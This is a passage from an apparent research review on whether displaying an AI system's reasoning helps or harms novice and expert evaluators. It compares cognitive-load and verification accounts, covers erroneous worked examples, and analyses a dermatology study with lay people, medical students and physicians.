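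Under the theory, whether experts or novices gain more depends on who can check the AI's answers, as another of the paper's examples shows. Avery and Blake classify images. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI system is right only 10% of the time, but both can always tell when it is right. Each accepts its correct answers and classifies the other images alone, so Avery's accuracy rises to 10% + 80% × 90% = 82% and Blake's to 10% + 50% × 90% = 55%.

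Someone with accuracy *h* who can perfectly check a system with accuracy *a* will reach an accuracy of *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*, provided that the system's errors are unrelated to her own. She gains *a*(1 − *h*) over working alone, so less skilled people gain more. With a system that is right 80% of the time, Avery would gain 16 percentage points and Blake 40. According to the verification argument, novices therefore benefit more than experts when everybody can check the reasoning, as with a maze.

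Displayed reasoning favours experts where checking requires knowledge that novices lack. Fok and Weld accept that people can verify an answer only if they know enough about the task to say what a solution would look like, which is easy for a maze but not for a prostate scan. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) likewise argues that explanations can help only when combined with what people already understand about the task. If Blake can't check the 80%-accurate system and accepts all its answers, Blake will still gain 30 points on average, but could have gained as much from the predictions alone and will repeat all the system's mistakes.

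Recognising a correct solution usually takes less knowledge than finding one. Fok and Weld draw here on psychologists who studied when one member of a group can convince the others of the right answer. One condition is that members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution. If the same holds for AI, displayed reasoning should help most the people who can follow the argument but could not have found it. People who know less can judge the argument only by how plausible it seems, and people who know more save time but would probably have been right anyway. Seufert's experiment with scientific texts fits this pattern, since the middle group gained the most from help.

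An experiment with 200 people supports the view's claim about checking. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked participants to guess a person's profession from a short biography, with help from a simple text classifier. About half of them also saw which words had influenced the classifier. On easy biographies, participants who saw these words followed the classifier's wrong answers less often than those who didn't. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder and disappeared for the hardest. Participants who saw the words also chose the right profession more often when the classifier was wrong, and that advantage narrowed on harder biographies, but not by a statistically significant amount. Zhang and colleagues infer that someone who is unsure of the answer has nothing to check the AI against.

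They varied the difficulty of the decision rather than the knowledge of the person. Difficulty depends partly on knowledge, since a case that is hard for a tenant may be easy for a property lawyer, but each can vary without the other. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which explanations reduced people's acceptance of wrong answers on the more complex mazes. A drawn path remains easy to check however large the maze is. They also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people rely on the AI more appropriately when predicting whether offenders would reoffend, a subject they knew something about, but not when predicting the type of forest cover on a piece of land.

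*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could not verify the solution to a task. Seeing either the model's reasoning traces or explanations it had written afterwards made them more likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong. The verification view predicts this result for people who have no way to check.

The evidence about experts is weaker. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke a task into parts and reviewed the AI's output critically, while novices more often copied it or checked it superficially. This fits the verification view, but careful reviewers do not necessarily catch more errors. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of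 user studies, concludes that experts usually gain more from explanations than novices. However, it counts knowledge of either AI or the subject as expertise, and people who understand AI may know little about the subject.

One result goes against this view. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna et al., 2025) reports that overconfident novices gained the most from explanations, 9.9 percentage points overall. Competent physicians who were appropriately unsure of themselves lost the most when the AI was wrong, 12.4 points. The second figure covers only the AI's errors, so it doesn't show that these physicians did worse overall, but they should have been able to catch those errors. Perhaps the modesty that makes good physicians willing to consider another opinion also makes them easier to persuade, in which case experts need both knowledge and confidence in it.

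### The conditions view

Researchers have defended the parts of the conditions view separately, mostly without reference to the expertise reversal effect. Combining them into a reply to that effect is an inference.

Learning from an AI's reasoning is different from using it to make a judgment. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of AI in cancer diagnosis, distinguishes people's performance with the AI's help from their performance alone afterwards. It argues that novices may gain the most while they have the help, but may also have the most to lose when they later work alone, if the AI saves them the effort through which they would have learned. Classroom experiments usually measure what learners can do once the guidance is gone. An evaluator still has the AI's reasoning in front of her when she decides, so it can help her even if she remembers none of it later. A format that is bad for teaching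 could therefore be good for judging.

The AI's accuracy can also determine whether displayed reasoning appears to help. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2021) reports that earlier experiments found that explanations improved decisions only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best combination of the two. In such experiments, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their scores.

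Suppose that displaying the AI's reasoning, rather than its prediction alone, raises readers' accuracy by 10 percentage points when the AI is right and lowers it by 20 when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right in 80% of cases, the average effect is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4 points. If it is right in 60%, the average effect is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 points. The effect changes sign when the AI is right two-thirds of the time. An experimenter can therefore turn a benefit into a harm by choosing different cases, without changing the readers or the reasoning. Two studies that seem to disagree about novices may have used AI systems of different accuracy.

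The format of an explanation can matter as much. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared two kinds of explanation on the same tasks. Listing the features behind a prediction did not improve people's decisions and made them more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. Showing similar examples led to better decisions and helped people and the AI together do better than either alone. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), written reasons from GPT-4 led people to accept more of its wrong answers and reject fewer of its right ones, while highlighting parts of the text had neither effect.

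Both studies used short explanations, but the range of formats has since grown. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) sorts the methods that language models use into nine groups by the reasoning they show the user, which ranges from none to a single chain, branching searches and logs of actions. It argues that even an accurate trace can make an error hard for a reader to find. Format does not always matter. The optimisation experiment in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* found lower mental demand with every format tested, although a task can feel easier without people judging answers any better.

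Timing can also affect the results. Fok and Weld note that several earlier experiments found anchoring when people saw an explanation before forming their own view. In the skin-diagnosis study, Columbia DBMI reports, even physicians deferred more when the AI's suggestion came first. Expertise may therefore appear to protect doctors much less in an experiment that always shows the AI's answer first than in one that asks for the doctor's opinion first.

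Expertise is hard to exclude from the conditions view, because whether a format lets someone check an answer depends partly on what she knows. The view differs from the verification view only if it includes the stronger claim that changing the format, the timing or the AI's accuracy affects the result more than changing the reader's expertise does. A fair test would vary all four in the same experiment.

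### Where the predictions differ

The table compares displayed reasoning with a bare prediction. "More accurate" means the evaluator makes the right decision more often when she sees the reasoning.

| Evaluator and AI answer | Reversal view | Verification view | Conditions view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, AI right | More accurate, because she understands the problem better | More accurate, but only because the reasoning persuades her | More accurate if the display makes her agree more |
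| Novice, AI wrong | More accurate if the steps give her enough to notice the error | Less accurate, because the reasoning persuades her here too | Less accurate, unless the format exposes the error or she answers first |
| Expert, AI right | Less accurate, or only slower if the case is easy | Equally or more accurate, because she recognises a sound argument | More accurate if the display makes her agree more |
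| Expert, AI wrong | Less accurate, because she has less working memory left to find the error | More accurate, because the reasoning shows her where it goes wrong | Less accurate, unless the format exposes the error or she answers first |

The least certain entry in the table is the reversal view's prediction for a novice when the AI is wrong. Learning experiments almost never use incorrect guidance, so the prediction assumes that judging an answer is similar to learning from one. If a flawed argument instead gives the novice a flawed schema, the reversal and verification views predict the same result in this case.

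This cell also shows whether novices gain judgment or only defer. A novice who defers more will do better whenever the AI is right, so an average over all cases can make deference look like better judgment. Deference is sometimes sensible. As Fok and Weld point out, someone who is right 60% of the time should, when unsure, follow a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even though it will occasionally mislead her. But she doesn't need to see the system's reasoning to follow its prediction. If the reasoning improves a novice's judgment, she should also reject more of the AI's wrong answers.

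For experts, the views differ most clearly in what they predict when the AI is right. If redundant reasoning overloads experts, they should do worse whether the AI is right or wrong. If the reasoning anchors them, they should do worse only when the AI is wrong and better when it is right, because the argument pulls them toward the AI's answer. An experiment can't distinguish overload from anchoring if it reports only experts' average accuracy or only a drop in their accuracy on the AI's errors. It would also help to compare experts who commit to an answer before they see the reasoning with experts who see it first, since committing first should reduce anchoring but would still leave experts with an argument to reconcile with their own reasoning.

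## Whether judging an AI answer is like studying a worked example

The reversal view treats an evaluator as a kind of learner. Suppose a student nurse is learning to set a drip from a worked example in her textbook. A litre of fluid over eight hours, through tubing that gives 20 drops per millilitre, comes to about 42 drops a minute. In the exam she will get other numbers and no example. On a ward, a qualified nurse asks an AI system for the rate and sees the same calculation. She has to decide whether to use it for this patient, and nobody will test her on it afterwards. They read the calculation for different purposes, and only the student can assume it is right.

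### How the two situations differ

The nurse needs the answer now, which weakens the prediction that showing full reasoning harms people who know the task. If the harm comes from being less prepared for later problems, as in the active-processing account, it would not affect her decision today. Redundant steps could still distract her while she is deciding.

Novices who have the help in front of them while judging an answer are more likely to show a benefit, but that benefit is harder to interpret. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, calls a task copyable if a person can get it right by repeating a correct verdict from the AI. Accepting or rejecting an answer is copyable, unlike an exam with new numbers, so a novice evaluator can score well without understanding anything. Trattner cites two experiments in which AI help produced little lasting learning. High-school students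 who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam than students who had practised without one, although a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this. Management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4, but afterwards they knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources.

The nurse's aim also makes the predicted harm less likely. A learner needs every step because she will have to carry them all out, but an evaluator can stop reading once she knows whether to accept the answer. An experienced nurse who has estimated about 40 drops a minute can see that the AI's answer is 42 and accept it without reading the steps. This protects her only to the extent that she can ignore the steps, and most of the expert readers of *Othello* could not ignore their notes.

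If the AI instead gives 31, she has a reason to read on. Its reasoning must contain something that hers doesn't, either a mistake or a consideration she missed, so it isn't redundant. Redundancy can therefore harm her mainly when she and the AI agree, and it could then lower her accuracy only if she rejected an answer she had reached herself. When they disagree, following the AI's reasoning may still be tiring, especially if it works in an unfamiliar order, but the effort goes into deciding whether to accept its answer.

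A textbook example is correct by design, so a student can trust a step that she doesn't yet follow. AI reasoning may be wrong, which strengthens the prediction about load and can reverse the one about accuracy. Load increases because an expert can skim a page she knows to be right, but has to check every line of an AI's argument for errors. The prediction about accuracy can reverse when the AI is wrong. Suppose it arrived at 31 by assuming tubing that gives 15 drops per millilitre, when the tubing actually gives 20. A nurse who knows that tubing varies will check the packet, but a student who doesn't know this will find no fault in the arithmetic and will set the drip a quarter too slow.

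### Worked examples that contain errors

Some teachers give students worked examples with deliberate mistakes and usually ask them to find and correct the mistakes. These erroneous examples are the closest classroom equivalent of fallible AI reasoning, because students have to judge the solution as well as follow it.

Große and Renkl (2007) tested incorrect worked examples with students learning probability. They helped only students with strong prior knowledge, and only with far transfer, meaning problems quite unlike the ones they had studied. Beginners are usually the ones who benefit from correct examples.

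This result is consistent with the expertise reversal effect. An erroneous example gives less guidance than a correct one, because students have to do part of the work themselves, so it should suit people who know more. But the result counts against the assumption that showing people AI reasoning gives them more guidance, because if the reasoning might be wrong, readers have to supply some of the knowledge themselves. The parallel is limited because experiments of this kind compare erroneous examples with correct ones or with problem-solving, whereas an evaluator who isn't shown the AI's reasoning sees only its prediction.

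Prior knowledge does not always affect how much students learn from examples. Stark, Kopp and Fischer randomly assigned 153 medical students to diagnostic examples with or without errors, and gave them either the correct result alone or more elaborate feedback. The students acquired diagnostic knowledge mainly when they had both the errors and the elaborate feedback, regardless of their prior knowledge. Perhaps prior knowledge matters less when students are given an explanation of the mistake and don't have to work it out themselves. Someone evaluating an AI answer usually gets no such explanation, and is not told whether the answer contains a mistake.

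On average, erroneous examples help only slightly. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers. Students who studied erroneous examples did 0.136 standard deviations better than students given correct examples or problems to solve, so the average student who used them outscored about 55% of the others. The examples helped more when they came with an explanation of the error or a prompt for students to explain it to themselves.

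Alemdag and colleagues don't mention prior knowledge in their abstract. Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer reviewed 40 studies in the same year. According to *Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary for lecturers at the University of Maine at Presque Isle (UMPI), they count prior knowledge among the conditions on which the benefit strongly depends, along with prompts, feedback and task complexity. UMPI recommends more error analysis as students gain expertise and warns against overwhelming novices with it.

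Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues found no gain from adding erroneous examples to the practice problems in an online fraction tutor for undergraduates (*Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*). Learning and the Brain reports that a 2023 meta-analysis found an average effect of 0.48 for ordinary worked examples in mathematics, and that correct examples were particularly beneficial.

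Learning from errors is probably easier in a classroom, where a teacher chooses a mistake for what it will teach and tells students to look for it. An AI system's mistakes are accidental, and a reader may come across one only after many sound arguments.

An experiment on judging AI answers had a result similar to Große and Renkl's. Morrison and colleagues asked people to classify birds with AI support and gave them explanations that were either correct or deliberately inconsistent with the picture. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports that the incorrect explanations lowered people's accuracy, particularly among non-experts.

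### What people learn from AI explanations

If displayed reasoning works like a worked example, people who have read it should later do better at the task without the AI. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), summarised by Trattner, tested this in three experiments on judging the nutrients in meals. People learned from the AI's explanations when these came without a recommendation. When people made their own decision and then saw a recommendation and an explanation together, they learned no more than people who only found out whether they had been right. They apparently had little reason to study the explanation when the answer was next to it.

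*Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) reports a similar result from 1,200 people who identified species in pictures. They were more accurate with the AI's help, but explanations made them repeat its answers more often, including the wrong ones. After working with the AI, they were not significantly better at the task.

Trattner's explanation is that people learn mainly by checking, and they see no need to check an answer they trust. An AI system that is always right might therefore teach people less than one they know makes mistakes, even if they read a correct explanation after every case. In Trattner's simulation, people checked 16% of claims when the assistant was always right and 57% when it sometimes erred. Three months later, the people with the fallible assistant were slightly better at judging new claims on their own, by a median of 3.6 percentage points.

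These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence about real people. One assumption is that people learn little from an explanation if they haven't checked the evidence first. Trattner concedes that this assumption is least plausible for novices, since they learn well from worked examples.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation that people would learn from even when they could see the AI's answer. They asked 628 online participants to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional people. One, Natalie, was 62 and not very active, and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. A one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of the AI's choice, pilates. A contrastive explanation named the exercise that many people would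 choose, resistance training, and explained only why pilates suited her better.

The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so that about 71% of them were right, and used GPT-4 to write the explanations. Each participant did five problems alone, then 14 with one kind of support or none, then five more alone. On the last five, with scores adjusted for performance on the first five, participants who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% right, those who had seen one-sided explanations got 39%, and those who had worked without AI got 32%. The difference between the two kinds of explanation was statistically significant (p = 0.02, d = 0.35), but the difference between one-sided explanations and no AI was not, after a correction for multiple comparisons.

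While participants had the AI's help, the kind of explanation made almost no difference. They got 56% right with contrastive explanations and 58% with one-sided ones, and both groups followed 58% of the AI's wrong recommendations. Across all the groups with AI support, people found the best exercise only 14% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 29% for people working alone. So contrastive explanations taught people more without making them better at catching the AI's errors.

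The design may be part of the reason. When the AI was wrong, the contrastive explanation compared its choice with an even worse one, so neither exercise on the screen was the right answer. Otherwise, a contrastive explanation resembles an erroneous example with the error explained, except that the error is one the reader might have made, not the AI's.

The participants were laypeople, and Buçinca and colleagues used the first five problems to adjust scores, not to compare participants with more and less knowledge. They found that people who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, a measure of willingness to weigh other views, learned more from contrastive explanations than low scorers did (52% right afterwards, against 42%). No group saw the recommendation without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation helped people learn more.

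*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) included a group that saw the AI's predictions without explanations. In August 2024, the researchers asked 160 people in the United States to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart. Participants classified six photographs alone, twelve with one of four kinds of support, and six more alone. They then described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, which were at most three sentences long. The AI's label was always right, but some participants saw explanations that described features of a different style.

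| What participants saw (40 people each) | Correct with support | Correct afterwards, alone | Change since the pretest, in points | Score for describing the styles, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 | 57.2 |
| Bare prediction | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 | 62.4 |
| Prediction with correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 | 60.0 |
| Prediction with incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 | 54.6 |

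The group that saw correct explanations and the group that saw bare predictions both improved by almost 14 points from the pretest, so the explanations apparently taught these novices no more than the correct labels did. The explanation group scored highest afterward, but it had started about seven points ahead of the prediction group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

With 40 people in each group and six photographs in the final test, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Participants could also look up the features of each style while they had the AI's support, so even the group that saw only the AI's predictions had some guidance.

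Spitzer and colleagues' data give little support to their conclusion, repeated in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task afterwards. People who had seen incorrect explanations did not classify buildings significantly worse than those who had seen predictions alone (p = 0.36) or correct explanations (p = 0.085), and they still improved by 11 points. However, their descriptions of the styles were significantly worse than those of people who had seen predictions alone (p = 0.046). Perhaps they learned to recognise the buildings from the labels and picked up the wrong reasons separately.

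While people had the AI's help, they were also less accurate with incorrect explanations than with correct ones (p = 0.02). Every label was right, so the incorrect explanations must have led some participants to reject correct answers, as Fok and Weld would expect when a good answer comes with a bad explanation. Because there were no wrong labels, the experiment doesn't test whether explanations help people find an AI's errors.

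Participants rated task load about the same for bare predictions (28.8%) and correct explanations (28.3%), and higher for incorrect explanations (33.6%). A few sentences of correct explanation therefore don't seem to add to a novice's load. Neither this experiment nor Buçinca and colleagues' tested anything as long as a full chain of thought.

### Where the analogy holds

Judging an AI answer is most like studying a worked example when the reader wants to learn and somebody has checked the reasoning. A student nurse who gets verified solutions from an AI system is studying worked examples in the ordinary sense. The classroom evidence applies to her, so she should see every step while she is a beginner and fewer as she improves. Gajos and Mamykina's results suggest that she would learn more if the system gave her the steps and left out the final figure.

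For an expert who approves routine answers from a reliable system, the prediction about cognitive load is the main one that applies. The extra load should slow her down more often than it makes her less accurate.

Correct worked examples are a poor model for someone checking an AI's answer for mistakes. Erroneous examples are a better model, and research on them gives some reason to expect that people who know the task will benefit more from seeing the AI's reasoning than beginners will. The evidence is thin, since Große and Renkl found a benefit only for far transfer and Stark and colleagues found no dependence on prior knowledge.

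Many people who use AI at work are also still learning their jobs. A junior doctor may read an AI system's reasoning both to treat a patient and to become a better doctor. Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that a display format can improve her skill without making her less likely to follow the AI when it is wrong.

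## An experiment on skin diagnosis with lay people, medical students and physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked lay people, medical students and primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs with help from an AI system. They varied how the system presented its answer and reported results separately for the cases it got right and the cases it got wrong, which is where the reversal, verification and conditions views differ. The preprint dates from December 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The more detailed results come from the preprint, which matches the two main figures Xu gave Columbia DBMI at the time of publication, a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21%.

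### How the experiment worked

In spring 2024, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). They first read a short tutorial on warning signs such as asymmetry and an irregular border. The AI was an image classifier trained by the researchers, who chose the photographs so that every participant saw it give ten right answers and two wrong ones.

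That summer, 320 medical students and 153 primary care physicians, who had practiced for six years on average, did a harder task. They looked at 12 photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, with the most likely first. Most of the photographs showed eczema, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a rare skin lymphoma, but the participants didn't know that and could choose from a list of 445 diseases. The AI was right in about 9.5 of the 12 cases. The main measure was top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which a participant's first diagnosis was correct.

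Each participant saw one of four displays. The simplest showed only a prediction and a confidence figure. The others added a heat map of the areas that had influenced the classifier, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation.

The classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, wrote the explanations. The researchers sent GPT-4V each photograph with the classifier's answer, right or wrong, and told it to list the reasons for that answer in short bullet points, include only criteria it was certain of, and say nothing else. The text was therefore a brief justification written after the diagnosis, which is very different from a chain of thought, and it expressed no doubt. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have made the tone more confident. A newer model might explain correct diagnoses better, but with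 the same instructions it might also defend wrong ones more convincingly.

The researchers also randomly assigned participants to one of two orders. In the human-first order, participants made their own diagnosis, then saw the AI's answer and could change their diagnosis. In the AI-first order, they made a diagnosis while seeing the photograph and the AI's answer, then made another after the researchers hid the AI's answer. Only the human-first participants gave an unaided diagnosis, so the gains and losses from seeing the AI's answer were measured only in that group.

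### What the text did for lay people

Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% when they saw the AI's answer. Nearly all of the gain came from mistaking fewer ordinary moles for melanoma. Their accuracy on melanomas rose by only half a point, which is not significant. The classifier alone was right in 83.3% of cases, so people would have done better by accepting its every answer. The combination therefore did not meet Fok and Weld's standard of complementary performance.

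The table shows how many percentage points lay people's accuracy changed once they saw each display.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text by GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, which suggests that people were deferring more to the AI rather than judging better.

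There is reasonable evidence that the text made people's answers depend more on the AI's, but only weak evidence about how much it helped or hurt. The gap between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong was 11.3 points wider with the text than with the bare prediction, which is a significant difference (p = 0.032). Neither the text's extra benefit when the AI was right (p = 0.183) nor its extra harm when the AI was wrong (p = 0.108) was significant. The text's 2.9-point advantage over all 12 photographs was not significant either (p = 0.102).

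One of the AI's mistakes shows why the text was persuasive. The classifier had labelled a harmless but unusual-looking mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." According to Xu and colleagues, the text rarely described signs that weren't there, and more often cited real warning signs that were only partly present or hard to make out. A lay reader could see that the mole was somewhat lopsided and conclude that the explanation was sound, but had no way of knowing how often harmless moles look like that. Fok and Weld call such errors "plausible but wrong".

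Lay people also seemed unable to tell good text from bad. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but they rated its explanation as poor, people gained about 11 points more from text than from heat maps, and about 9 points more than from similar photographs. When the AI was wrong, the text also made people's confidence a less reliable guide to their accuracy (p < 0.001), so they were less able to tell which of their answers needed a second opinion.

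These results count against the reversal view's prediction that reasoning would help novices notice errors. They fit both the verification view and the version of the conditions view in which a display works mainly by making people agree with the AI.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the model hurt people more when it was wrong than it helped them when it was right (Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). Part of that difference is arithmetic, because people who are right 70% of the time can gain at most 30 points from good advice but can lose 70 from bad advice. If they started at 70% both on the photographs the model got right and on those it got wrong, the text produced about 44% of the possible gain and 30% of the possible loss, which would suggest they could sometimes recognise bad advice. But photographs that fool a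 classifier may well fool people too. If people's unaided accuracy on those photographs was only 48%, the text also produced 44% of the possible loss, and the results give no sign that people could recognise bad advice.

### How accurate the AI has to be

Weighting these gains and losses by how often the AI is right or wrong gives the average effect at any level of AI accuracy. When the AI gives ten right answers and two wrong ones, the average gain from the text is (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12, or about 7.7 points. For the bare prediction it is (10 × 8.6 − 2 × 14.6) / 12, or about 4.7, which matches the reported 4.8 apart from rounding.

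By the same figures, the text adds 4.8 points compared with the bare prediction when the AI is right and subtracts 6.5 when it is wrong. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the text's average advantage is 4.8*a* − 6.5(1 − *a*), which is zero when *a* = 6.5 / 11.3. The text therefore does better on average only if the AI is right in more than about 57.5% of cases.

| AI accuracy | Change with bare prediction | Change with text |
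|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 |
| 57.5% | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 70% | +1.6 | +3.1 |
| 83.3% | +4.7 | +7.7 |
| 95% | +7.4 | +11.7 |

At the break-even point, both displays leave people less accurate than they would be working alone. The text starts to help when the AI is right about 61% of the time, and the bare prediction at about 63%. So if average accuracy is all that matters, lay people should see the text whenever the AI is accurate enough to be worth showing to them. This conclusion is more favourable to the text than the warnings about deference suggest.

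However, some mistakes are worse than others, and average accuracy counts them all equally. Someone who mistakes melanoma for a harmless mole may put off treatment she needs, whereas the opposite mistake leads to an unnecessary trip to the doctor. In the experiment, the text prevented 48 mistakes for every 13 it caused, compared with the bare prediction. It would lose its advantage if the mistakes it caused were, on average, about 3.7 times as serious as the ones it prevented. That could easily happen with an AI system that tends to miss melanomas.

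The calculation also assumes that people respond to each right or wrong answer in the same way however often the AI makes mistakes. Someone who found it was wrong 40% of the time would probably stop trusting it. And the figures of 4.8 and 6.5 points both have standard errors of almost 4 points, so the true break-even point could be far from 57.5%.

### The physicians' results

Before seeing the AI's answer, the physicians ranked the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. Seeing the answer raised this to 33%. They included the correct diagnosis anywhere in their list of three 16.1% of the time before seeing the answer and about 60% after, so they often added the AI's suggestion without putting it first.

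The displays ranked differently for physicians than for lay people. The bare prediction raised the physicians' top-1 accuracy by 25.8 points, the heat map by 21.6, the similar photographs by 21.0 and the text by 17.7. The text also gave the smallest gain when any of the three diagnoses could count as correct, at 36.9 points compared with 45.0 for the bare prediction.

Lay people did 2.9 points better with written reasons than with the bare prediction, and physicians did 8.1 points worse, but neither difference is statistically significant. If both differences were real, they would be a full reversal. For the physicians, Xu and colleagues give p = 0.268 in the main text and 0.205 in the supplement, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 4. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with only the model's prediction, but doesn't mention that their advantage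 over clinicians who were given written reasons could be due to chance.

The text's disadvantage came from cases in which the AI was right, where physicians who saw the text gained 10.0 points less than those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.105). When the AI was wrong, the text group did 2.8 points better (p = 0.649). If the first difference is real, the text led physicians to reject correct diagnoses, which is the opposite of the effect anchoring would have had.

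Redundancy doesn't explain it well either, because physicians who were right in about one case in nine can't have already known much of what was in the text. Perhaps they read the reasons, compared them with the photograph and found them unconvincing. Spitzer and colleagues' participants did something similar when they rejected correct labels that came with incorrect explanations. Xu and colleagues also suggest that the physicians were cautious about the text, but did not ask participants about mental effort, which might have shown whether the text overloaded them.

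The text did have one clear advantage for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy much better with it than without any AI (correlations of 0.49 and 0.08, p = 0.018 for the difference). When the AI was wrong, the other explanations weakened this match, but the text did not. A physician who knows when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist, so this advantage may matter more in practice than a few points of accuracy. The finding needs to be repeated with more physicians, though, because a correlation of 0.49 with the reported p-value of 0.010 implies that the text group had only about 26.

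### Whether the physicians resisted the AI's errors

Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians were resilient when the AI was wrong, and they describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall". Wrong AI answers changed physicians' accuracy by no more than about 2 points with any display, and none of the changes was significant. In their abstract, they also claim that physicians benefited whether or not the AI was accurate, but they found no significant benefit when it was wrong.

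The physicians had very little accuracy to lose, which is a problem for this conclusion. Wrong advice can lower people's scores only on cases they would otherwise have got right. If the physicians were right 11.5% of the time on the photographs that the AI got wrong, they could have accepted every wrong suggestion and lost only 11.5 points, compared with the 21.1 points that lay people who saw the text lost.

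*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how people rely on biased AI systems, counts over-reliance only when a person's first decision is correct, the AI's advice is wrong and the person changes her decision. In the skin diagnosis experiment, each of the 26 physicians saw about 2.5 wrong answers from the AI. Because the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, there were about seven cases in which the text could have led a physician to abandon a correct diagnosis, far too few to show that physicians can resist a persuasive argument.

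Top-1 accuracy also misses deference to the AI when a physician switches from one wrong diagnosis to another. For example, if the patient has eczema and she changes her answer from psoriasis to the AI's suggestion of Lyme disease, her score stays the same. Lay people could not make this kind of switch because their task had only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to the AI's wrong answer must have given up a right one.

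An earlier experiment suggests that physicians do make such changes. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, gave dermatologists and primary care physicians a similar task, with AI suggestions but no explanations. Wrong suggestions lowered top-1 accuracy by 1.2 points in each group, which was not significant. But when the AI was wrong and none of a physician's own three diagnoses was right, dermatologists made the AI's suggestion their leading diagnosis 10% of the time, and primary care physicians 14%. Physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of the cases where the AI was wrong.

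These figures show that a small change in accuracy can hide a larger amount of deference. But we can't tell from them how often physicians who had a correct answer gave it up, because most physicians didn't have one.

The physicians in the skin experiment may also have been reluctant to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The AI was right about 79% of the time, but after seeing its answers the physicians put the right diagnosis first only 33% of the time. If they ignored most of its advice, they would have ignored most of its bad advice too, even without recognising the errors. Evidence that they recognised the errors would be that they adopted the AI's wrong suggestions less readily than its right ones.

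It is hard to name a disease from a single photograph without examining the patient or knowing her history, so these results don't mean that the physicians were bad doctors. Guessing at random would almost never succeed, and even the dermatologists in Groh and colleagues' experiment had a top-1 accuracy of only 27%, compared with 14% for the primary care physicians. Still, the physicians in the skin experiment had little expertise in the task. A fairer test would use a task that physicians usually get right on their own. Experiments with radiologists come closer to that.

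### What the medical students add

The lay people and the physicians did different tasks, which Xu and colleagues say are not directly comparable. A lay person would get half of the moles right on average by guessing, and GPT-4V's instructions differed for the two audiences. The researchers therefore compared the physicians with the medical students, who did the same task. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

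This comparison removes the difference in tasks, so it is better evidence than the contrast between lay people and physicians that expertise protects people. But students who know even less about skin disease also have little accuracy to lose, so the problem of low accuracy remains.

Xu and colleagues' measure of deference adds to the problem. They called participants deferential if all their correct answers were on photographs that the AI also got right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). It was 7.3 points lower among people who rated themselves more knowledgeable about skin disease than among those who rated themselves less knowledgeable (p = 0.005).

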